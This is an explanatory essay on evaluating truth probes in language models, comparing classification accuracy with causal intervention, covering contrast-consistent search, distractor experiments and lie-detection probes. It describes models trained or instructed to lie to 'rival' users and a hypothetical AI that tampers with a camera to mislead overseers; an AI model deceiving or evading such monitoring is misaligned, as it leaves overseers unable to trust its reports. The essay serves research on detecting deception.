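# Judging truth probes in language models by classification accuracy or by causal intervention

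## Truth probes, directions and interventions

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses some of the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement to classify the statement as true or false. Some researchers want this classification to match the facts, while others want it to match what the model internally represents as true. The second is harder to check, because what the model represents as true can differ from both the facts and the model's output.

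People build these probes because language models are not usually trained to output the truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) explain in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot catch. They argue that making the model bigger probably won't help, because the problem comes from the training objective and has little to do with ability.

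Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had already named the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and illustrated it with a toy example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and it carries out the series whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. To predict the footage correctly, the system must in some sense have registered the tampering, even though the footage doesn't show it. The problem is how to get that information out of the system.

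Training a system on questions that people can answer may not make it honest on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two quite different mechanisms would pass this training equally well. One translates what the system has worked out into human terms, and the other computes what a human viewer would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only in cases that nobody can check. Any probe fitted to human labels could have the same problem, which is why methods that need no labels are appealing. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) still justify such methods on the grounds that human feedback becomes less and less reliable on tasks beyond human ability.

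A more everyday reason to build truth probes is to detect lies. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. The denial is true for one model and a lie for the other, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone which one is lying.

Writers often say that a truth probe finds what a model "believes". In the modest sense needed here, a belief is an internal state that tracks how things are and that the model uses to work out what to say.

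### What a probe reads

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

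Fitting a probe requires choosing a position in the text and a layer of the model. In models that generate text, each position draws only on itself and on earlier positions. The activation over "Chicago" in "The city of Chicago is in Canada" therefore cannot reflect whether the statement is true, because the country comes later. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) read the activation over the punctuation mark that ends each statement, using layer 15 for LLaMA-2-13B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that early layers appear to capture surface features of the text, and that probes fitted there carry over poorly to other statements.

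Most truth probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\theta$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. If $p(x)$ is above 0.5, the probe labels the input "true". The weights form a vector with as many entries as the activation, so they define a direction in activation space, the space of all possible activations. The probe measures how far an activation extends along that direction and is unaffected by any component at right angles to it.

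This only works if the model encodes the feature along a fixed direction, which seems roughly true for some features. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative wording, across several models and tasks. It is much less clear whether a single direction captures truth as well as one captures sentiment.

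### Finding a direction from labels

Given a few hundred statements labeled true or false, logistic regression starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them until the probe gives high probabilities to the true statements and low ones to the false. The only criterion is how well the probe separates the two groups.

Difference in means is cruder. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false statements, and subtract:

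$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

This method requires no fitting. Marks and Tegmark turned it into a probe, which they call a mass-mean probe. The two methods can give nearly the same direction. For sentiment in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 99% between the two directions, where 100% would mean that they coincide. The directions can also differ when another feature varies in the data along a direction that is not at right angles to the one of interest.

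### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues developed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a probe without labels. It uses the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, and looks for a direction along which the model's activations are consistent with that rule.

1. Turn each yes-no question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
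2. Run the model on both versions and record an activation for each. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last token at the last layer.
3. Average all the "Yes" activations and subtract that mean from each of them, then do the same separately for the "No" activations. Without this step, the plainest difference between the two halves would be the final word.
4. Fit a linear probe that assigns a probability $p^+$ to the "Yes" version and $p^-$ to the "No" version, choosing the weights that minimise the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

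$$L = (1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

5. To answer a question, take the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. Above 0.5, the answer is "yes".

The first term of the loss, consistency, penalizes pairs of probabilities that don't sum to one. A probe could minimize this term alone by outputting 0.5 for everything. The second term, confidence, penalizes such uncertain outputs, but is zero when both probabilities are zero. Adding the two terms penalizes both of these trivial solutions. The loss is only 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, compared with 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1 for 0 and 0.

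CCS separates statements into two groups but does not identify which group is true, because a probe that gives every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.1 has the same loss as a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues sketched a way to settle this with conjunctions ("A and B"), but in their evaluations they tried both labellings and kept the more accurate one.

Besides blocking the lazy solution, the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem (2025) found this in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* by removing each term in turn. Accuracy fell much further without the confidence term than without the consistency term, which is surprising for a method promoted for its use of consistency. A low loss also does not show that a probe has found truth, since *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten,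 Bloem and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that an arbitrary probe can match the loss of any CCS probe.

### What the original experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. The datasets covered sentiment, news topics, story endings, common sense and inference between sentences, all recast as questions with two possible answers. The main baseline was zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model the question and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. They calibrated this baseline so that it chose each answer half the time. They used logistic regression trained on the correct labels as a ceiling.

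| Method | Mean accuracy | Spread across prompt wordings (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, calibrated | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

These averages leave out T0, a model whose training had included nine of the ten datasets. The four-point gain is modest and uneven across models. CCS did about two points worse than prompting on RoBERTa and nearly thirteen points better on T5. People were surprised that a method with no labels and no access to the model's answers could compete with prompting at all.

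In a second experiment, closer to the motive for the work, Burns and colleagues put a string of wrongly answered questions before each prompt to try to make the models give more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models. In UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering, the accuracy of prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A string of correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, and the result does not establish that CCS recovered knowledge the model's answers concealed. Burns and colleagues did not test a model that actively lied, and listed that as a limitation.

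Because the scoring keeps the better of two labellings, no probe can score below 50%, and even a useless one will tend to score above it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge* did not measure how well untrained probes do. A later re-examination, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested probes with random weights and found that they averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. CCS still scored higher, but its lead over random probes was smaller than its lead over 50%.

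The simplest way to score a probe is by its accuracy on held-out statements of the same kind it was fitted on. Many researchers prefer AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which does not depend on the choice of cut-off. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A harder test is to score the probe out of distribution, on statements of a different kind from those used to fit it. CCS did fairly well on this test, averaging 71.8% accuracy when Burns and colleagues fitted it on Amazon product reviews alone and transferred it to other datasets.

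A simpler method takes the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair and uses the direction along which those differences vary most. It reached 70.1% accuracy, almost as good as CCS. This suggests that correctness was a salient feature in these datasets, accounting for much of the variation in the activations. Many properties unrelated to truth can also be salient, and the experiment doesn't show what CCS would find if one of them were more salient than correctness.

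### Steering, ablation and patching

The methods described so far examine activations without changing them. Lincroft and colleagues distinguish observation, which shows what a model represents, from intervention, which shows what the model uses by changing an activation and watching the output. The common interventions are easiest to understand with sentiment, where the right answer is obvious.

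Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha\theta$. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the opening of a glowing film review and added larger and larger negative multiples of their sentiment direction. The continuations became steadily more negative about the film but stayed mostly coherent.

Ablation removes the component of $x$ along a direction and leaves the rest unchanged. If $u$ is the direction scaled to length one, ablation replaces $x$ with $x - (x \cdot u)\,u$. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. A model with perfect accuracy on a two-way choice would fall from 100% to 62% under the same proportional loss. One can also fit a new probe after ablation to see what information is left.

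Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Marks and Tegmark asked a model to label the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE. They ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the activations. Then they reran the Chicago version, swapping in the saved activations one at a time, and recorded how far each swap pushed the model towards TRUE. Swaps mattered over the city's name, over the end of the statement, and at the last position, where the answer forms. They suspected that the activations at the end of the statement stored its truth value, so they fitted their probes there.

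Patching offers more control than ablation, which may damage several things at once. The Chicago and Toronto prompts share their language, format and topic, so swapping an activation between them leaves those unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that what a result shows depends on which run the activation is copied from. Copying from the Toronto run into the Chicago run tests whether an activation is sufficient to produce the answer TRUE. Copying the other way tests whether the original activation was necessary for that answer, and neither property implies the other.

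Researchers who intervene on truth directions usually report the normalised indirect effect (NIE), which is the share of the gap between a model's treatment of true and false statements that the intervention closes.

Schouten and Bloem observe that work on truth probes has used "direction" in two senses. It can mean the direction that best separates true statements from false ones, or the direction in which one must push an activation for the model to treat a false statement as true. The two directions can differ. Is it enough, then, for a truth probe to separate true statements from false ones, or must someone also show, by intervening, that the model's behaviour depends on what the probe detects?

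## Classification tests and the salient-feature objection

A probe's accuracy is good evidence that it has found truth only if few other features could produce the same score. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share, so a probe that respects those properties has probably found truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues disputed this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) with a short proof and experiments.

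### Any yes-no feature can have zero loss

Take any yes-no feature of a question $q$, and write $h(q) = 1$ if the question has it and $h(q) = 0$ if it doesn't. The feature could be whether the question mentions an animal. Now let a probe output the feature on the "Yes" half of the contrast pair and its complement on the "No" half:

$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q)$$

Substituting these into the CCS loss gives

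$$L = \big(1 - h(q) - (1 - h(q))\big)^2 + \min\big(h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\big)^2 = 0 + 0$$

The consistency term is 0 because everything in it cancels. The confidence term is also 0, because $h(q)$ is either 0 or 1 and the smaller of $h(q)$ and $1 - h(q)$ is therefore always 0. The probe's answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which is $h(q)$ again. This probe therefore has the lowest possible loss. It answers "yes" to every question about an animal, so it gets "Are cats mammals?" right and "Are cats reptiles?" wrong, with the same confidence.

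A second theorem covers real probes, whose outputs fall slightly short of 0 and 1 because the squashing function only approaches those values. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing both probabilities $p$ with $1 - p$ on those questions leaves the loss unchanged. For example, a pair of 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. Both pairs miss a total of one by 0.1, so the consistency term stays at 0.01, but the answer flips from "yes" to "no". Any pattern of answers can be produced this way without changing the loss. The theorem uses a symmetric version of the confidence term, because the original depends only on how close outputs are to 0, not to 1.

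Both theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe can compute "mentions an animal" in the required form only if the model encodes the right quantity along some direction, and even then the fitting procedure might find a different direction. So CCS could still find truth in practice, but the loss would not be the reason. Truth would have to be easier to find in the activations than competing features, which depends on the model, the data and the prompt.

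### Experiments with distractors

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding rival features. They mainly used Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind language model, and compared CCS with two methods that don't use consistency. The first, principal component analysis (PCA), uses the direction of greatest variation, as described in the previous section. The second, k-means, sorts the differences between the two halves into two clusters.

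In the first experiment, the model read film reviews, each followed by a verdict of "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues then appended "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word for both halves of a contrast pair. CCS, PCA and k-means all classified the reviews well without the extra words, but accuracy fell to 50% with them. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the extra word instead. CCS results varied with its random starting weights, and a substantial number of its probes detected the extra word with 100% accuracy.

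The sentiment of the reviews was still visible in the activations as a smaller division within the banana and shed groups. Logistic regression with labels could also find it, although Farquhar and colleagues scored that method on its own training data. The unsupervised methods had instead picked out the more prominent feature, the difference between banana and shed.

The next experiment used a distractor that could plausibly occur in a real dataset. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and said whether she thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. All three methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and this time CCS did so consistently. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model that Google had tuned to follow instructions, and appeared clearly only when the prompt repeated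 Alice's opinion several times.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe would give exactly the same results if it only detected whether Alice's verdict matches the answer word, which appears a little later in the prompt. The results therefore don't show that the probe found Alice's belief, as simulated by the model.

In a third experiment, the prompt stated no opinion about the item in question. It showed Alice sorting texts by topic, correctly except when the topic was a company, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies while staying accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the right answer, and T5-FLAN-XXL was unaffected. This result is weaker evidence than those of the first two experiments, but it is the closest to the case people worry about, in which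 a probe predicts what some character would say.

In their last test, Farquhar and colleagues varied the instructions instead of adding a distractor. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Telling Chinchilla to take each question literally and avoid common myths raised accuracy, most of all for PCA and k-means. Other models showed less of a pattern. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method which detects knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. That seems too strong, since an instruction to avoid myths may change what the model works out about an answer, and a perfect probe's output would then change too. Still, someone without labels has no principled way to choose between the prompts.

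### How a probe can detect a word that both halves share

At first sight, it is puzzling that CCS produced the banana result. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both the same probability, and its loss would be at least 1 on every pair.

The answer came out of an online discussion between Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, and Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*. The probe doesn't detect the distractor alone. It detects the exclusive-or of the distractor and the answer word, which is 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds:

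| End of the prompt | Answer word is "positive" | Last word is "Banana" | Exactly one of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that outputs the last column gives the two halves of every pair opposite values, so its loss is zero. It labels every "Shed" review positive and every "Banana" review negative. This is the probe from the theorem, with the extra word as the feature $h$.

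The mean subtraction in CCS removes the answer word itself, whose column averages 1 in the "positive" half and 0 in the "negative" half. But it leaves the last column intact, because that column averages 0.5 in both halves. A stricter clean-up that removed every combination like the last column would also remove correctness, which the probe is meant to find. Whether "positive" is the correct answer depends on the answer word and the sentiment of the review together, and on neither alone.

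This explanation works only if the model encodes the exclusive-or along its own direction, because no linear probe can compute it from the two separate features. Shah suggested that models often do encode such combinations, even useless ones. Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but reports in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) that Shah was right.

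Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B statements about the locations of cities, some of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. A linear probe could detect, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, whether a statement began with "Alice:" or contained a negation, but not both (the exclusive-or of the two features). The model has no obvious use for this information. Marks then subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the unnegated statements, as CCS does. Probes could no longer detect the negation, but they could still detect the exclusive-or.

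One person who tried a similar test on product reviews with a different model got a less clear result, reporting over 90% accuracy for each feature alone but at most 75% for their exclusive-or.

These combinations make accuracy harder to interpret, even for probes fitted with labels. Suppose every training statement is affirmative. "True" and "true, unless negated" then agree on all of the training data, so labels can't separate them. Code truth as $t = \pm 1$ and let $n = +1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. If the model encodes $t$ and $t \cdot n$ equally strongly, logistic regression will use both, and the probe's score will be

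$$s = t + t \cdot n$$

This equals $2t$ on affirmative statements, so the probe classifies them perfectly, but it equals zero on negated statements, where the probe can only guess. If the combination is stronger, the probe scores below chance on negated statements.

Most probes don't fail this badly. Marks found that a truth probe fitted on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's. The likely reason is that models encode the exclusive-or of two features more weakly than the features themselves. In Marks's data, the negation and the name were among the three directions of greatest variation, while their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth onwards. Probes carried over less well from affirmative to negated statements.

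### Failures on negated sentences

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann had already reported in 2023 that probes for LLaMA-30B did poorly on negation. They trained the probes on labeled true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, and the probes did well on topics left out of the training data. But on simple negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of the six probes scored worse than chance. Performance was still poor after they added one set of negated statements to the training data, along with the affirmative version of every test statement.

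Scores below chance would be expected if the probes had relied mainly on whether the unnegated claim is true. Schouten and Bloem found three directions, all at right angles to one another, in Llama-2-7B's activations for statements about cities. One separated true statements from false ones, another separated them by whether the unnegated claim was true, and the third detected negation. Fitting a probe on both negated and unnegated statements would allow it to tell the first two directions apart.

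Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS, using plain statements and their negations as contrast pairs. The losses were tiny, between 0.002 and 0.004 for linear probes, yet accuracy was only 53% to 56%, barely above the 50% minimum for CCS scoring. These probes met the consistency condition almost perfectly but barely distinguished true statements from false ones, as the theorem allows. The choice of layer may explain part of the failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann used only late layers, where other work has found CCS less reliable.

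### Where the accuracy comes from

CCS still reached high accuracy on many datasets. If consistency were responsible, CCS should behave differently from methods that ignore it, such as PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions, since $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Exceeding that figure is a fairly weak test, because two methods that both detect truth would also tend to fail on the same hard questions. PCA and k-means also did about as well as CCS on Chinchilla and varied less from run to run, which is stronger evidence against consistency being responsible.

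The accuracy of random probes supports the same conclusion. Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that they averaged 75% on easier datasets. Choosing the better of two labellings can't account for much of this, because with several hundred test questions it would raise random guessing only a few points above 50%. A random direction must therefore carry information about which answer is correct, as one would expect if correctness dominates the differences between the two halves. Roger used only datasets on which a labeled probe reached at least 90%, so the 75% figure probably overstates how well random probes do in general.

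Roger also checked whether accurate CCS probes give consistent probabilities on new questions. Some classified test questions well but had a loss above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything. They often called both halves of a pair true, or both false. The final answer could still be right because it depends on the average of the two outputs, so a confident correct output can outweigh a mistaken one.

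Small changes to the text also mattered. In GPT-J, an open model trained only to predict text, appending "That's right!" to the prompt made last-layer CCS probes much less accurate. Logistic regression was unaffected, so the activations still contained the information. Reading the activations eight layers earlier largely fixed the problem.

Schouten and Bloem explain why prominence matters so much to CCS. If activations barely vary along a direction, a probe on that direction outputs about 0.5 for everything, so its outputs for the two halves of a pair sum to about one whatever the direction represents. Consistency between the halves therefore has to be judged relative to how much the activations vary. The confidence term approximates this by favouring directions with a lot of variation, even when truth isn't one of them. They replaced the CCS loss with a calculation that ranks directions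 directly by relative consistency. It has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights. Ordinary CCS was very sensitive to those weights on some datasets, and its accuracy on one set of inference questions ranged from 49% to 90% depending only on them.

Schouten and Bloem's ranking also revealed a distractor that nobody had planted. In COPA, one of the datasets in the original CCS experiments, the task is to choose which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. CCS usually does little better than chance on it. The top-ranked direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, with "His guests went hungry" at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second-ranked direction gave the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly more than the best CCS probe. So the model did encode something close to correctness, but the method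 ranked sentiment above it, and labels were needed to tell which direction was which.

### Newer methods and more realistic data

The salient-feature objection also applies to many methods newer than CCS. Canavan and colleagues tested a wide range of them on Llama 3.1 8B, including prompting methods and probes trained on labelled, easier questions. Their first test used school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and added a distracting feature to one of the two solutions at random. When the feature was a statement in the prompt that a character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2.

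A second test used political claims that journalists had fact-checked. Each claim had one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Every method sorted the claims by political leaning when the prompt asked about it, and nearly every method still did when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning is more salient to the model than accuracy. That is plausible, but they infer this salience from the methods' behaviour, so that behaviour can't independently support the explanation. Schouten and Bloem's case is stronger because they measured variation in the activations directly.

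A method without labels can also fail because the concept its user wants does not stand out to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a later method that searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. The paper tests it on a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, a preference the model was not told about. As expected, the method did no better than guessing. Methods without labels can recover only concepts that already stand out to the model, and they cannot identify which of those the user wants.

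### One probe, two meanings

Labels help distinguish the features a probe might be reading only on examples where those features disagree. The cleanest example so far is a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026). The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so it can't succeed by always choosing the same letter.

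Suppose someone fits a truth probe on ally trials alone, where the model is honest. On every such trial, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are the same, so fitting a probe to predict the truth produces the same probe as fitting one to predict the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing on more ally trials can't show which of the two the probe measures.

Rival trials can, since there the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Let $A_{\text{truth}}$ be the probe's AUROC for truth on rival trials, where trials with true bit 1 are the positive examples. Now score the same probe on the prescribed answer. The positive and negative examples trade places, so the AUROC becomes the chance that a trial with true bit 0 scores above one with true bit 1. Counting ties as one half, this gives

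$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - A_{\text{truth}}$$

The probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must sum to one whatever the model is doing, so a score of 0.006 for truth means a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu got that score from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, after rewarding it for playing the game well. The trained model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. A researcher who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. But a second probe, fitted on ally and rival trials together and tested on the same activations, scored 1.000. The same contrast appeared in other models that had learned to lie reliably:

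| Model, trained by reward | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the last two rows, the models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the probes fitted on ally trials mostly tracked the truth. Aliasing therefore leaves more than one meaning consistent with the fitting data, but it doesn't determine which one a probe will end up with. A low score also doesn't show that the probe followed the prescribed answer in particular, because when a model never makes a mistake, the prescribed answer is the same as the answer the model is about to give.

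The comparison between the two probes isn't fair, because the second used about 700 examples and the first about 350, and only the second had labeled examples of lying. Jayabahu didn't run a version with equal amounts of data, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. It does show that the true bit was still linearly readable in a model that always lied about it to rivals. But a monitor for a model that nobody has yet caught lying would have no labeled lies to learn from.

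A further experiment avoids the difference in data. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, without any extra training, and varied the wording of the instructions. Probes refitted for each wording on the ally trials, which were the honest examples, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the dishonest rival trials. A single probe, fitted only on the ally trials for a reference wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the refitted probe and the fixed probe both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986.

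The successful probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than detecting truth, because the prompt in this game states the secret bit outright. Jayabahu built a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, probes could read a stated bit by layer 4, while probes for the inferred bit stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only later. This is evidence against simple copying. But this model was following instructions to deceive, and three attempts to use reward to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred bit all failed.

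Even a perfect score on rival trials shows only that a linear probe can recover the bit, and the model may not use the direction the probe reads. When Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma model along the successful probe's direction, at most 2 in 1,000 of its answers became truthful.

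## The argument that intervention should decide

One argument gives a steering result like Jayabahu's the final word on whether a probe has found a belief:

1. A probe can read a feature from a model's activations even if the model never uses that feature.
2. A belief is something the model uses in working out what to say.
3. If the model uses what the probe reads, changing the activations along the probed direction will change what the model does.

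So a truth probe should be judged by whether changing the probed direction changes the model's behaviour, for instance by making the model call a false statement true.

The premises support only the weaker conclusion that a probe hasn't found a belief if its direction has no effect. A direction that does have an effect could still represent something else the model uses, such as the opinion of an expert mentioned in the prompt. The argument also covers only a belief's effects, but a belief has to track how things are too. An accuracy test checks this by comparing the probe's classifications with the facts.

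### The older dispute over grammar

The first premise comes from research on grammar. In the late 2010s, many researchers fitted probes to read parts of speech and sentence structure from language models, and took high accuracy as a sign that the models had learned grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether the probes had learned the task themselves. They gave each word a random part of speech, used the same one wherever the word appeared, and fitted probes to predict these labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's label.

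On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random ones (the control task), so its high score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a much wider gap. Using the control task could also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but the gap between their accuracy on real and random labels was 5.4 points larger on the second.

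*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticises the control task because it doesn't much resemble real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label.

Control tasks make accuracy more informative, but a probe could pass one and still detect information the model doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes recovered tense and grammatical number about equally well whether or not a model's training task required them. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used intervention to find out what information BERT, a model Google trained to fill in missing words, does use. They fitted a linear classifier for a grammatical property, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this on what was left until no classifier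 did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words, using the removal of the same number of random directions as a control.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
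| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Probes could identify where phrases begin and end fairly well, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in BERT's accuracy after removal, although six properties are too few to detect anything but a strong relationship. The control matters most for grammatical relations, in the first row. Removing them took away 738 directions, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much, so most of that loss has little to do with grammar.

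These results support the first premise but show a weakness in the third. In the experiment above, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, more than removing random directions did. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have finished using phrase boundaries before the point where they intervened. So an intervention with no effect shows only that the model doesn't rely on the direction at that layer for that task.

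*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports similar evidence about truth. A linear probe on the language model Minerva-7B distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy, but its direction gave no control over the mechanism that kept the model producing a falsehood. Directions from the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into likely output words, did give control. However, with 77% accuracy, the probe could be a poor estimate of a direction that the model does use.

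### Intervention instead of accuracy

The strongest version of the argument is that researchers should judge truth probes by intervention alone. Hardly anyone seems to defend this outright. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to explain how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour), comes fairly close, since it excludes from the field any work that relies on probing alone. But this exclusion concerns what counts as a mechanistic explanation, and the survey includes work that finds directions with probes and then checks them by intervening. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly uses probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to confirm them, but it accepts that a correlation may be enough if it holds on new data.

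Judging probes by intervention alone could favour one that steers the model well but detects the concept little better than a random direction does. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tested directions that two fine-tuning methods had learned for changing a model's behaviour. Across 11 tasks, these directions were useful for steering but detected the relevant concepts only slightly better than random directions did. Random directions did far better than guessing, so the fine-tuned ones could still detect the concepts to some extent. Directions found by a different method did well at both steering and detection.

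Interventions are also imprecise. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures two things: completeness, which is how thoroughly an intervention changes the model's representation of the target property, and selectivity, which is how little it changes everything else. It combines them into a reliability score, their harmonic mean:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of only 0.45. The revised version of the study, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025), reports a trade-off between completeness and selectivity for every method tested, and finds that linear interventions are almost always less reliable than nonlinear ones. Steering and ablation along a truth direction are both linear. A strong intervention may change the sentiment or topic as well as the truth value, while a weak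 one may leave the truth value mostly intact.

Even when an intervention changes only what it was meant to change, its result can fit more than one explanation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that if removing either of two properties has the same effect on behaviour, the experiment can't show which one was responsible.

### Intervention as well as accuracy

Most people who appeal to intervention want it in addition to accuracy. Marks and Tegmark responded to the early critics of truth probes with both kinds of test. They checked whether probes fitted on one set of statements could classify quite different ones. They also added the probes' directions to the model's activations, which often made the model treat false statements as true.

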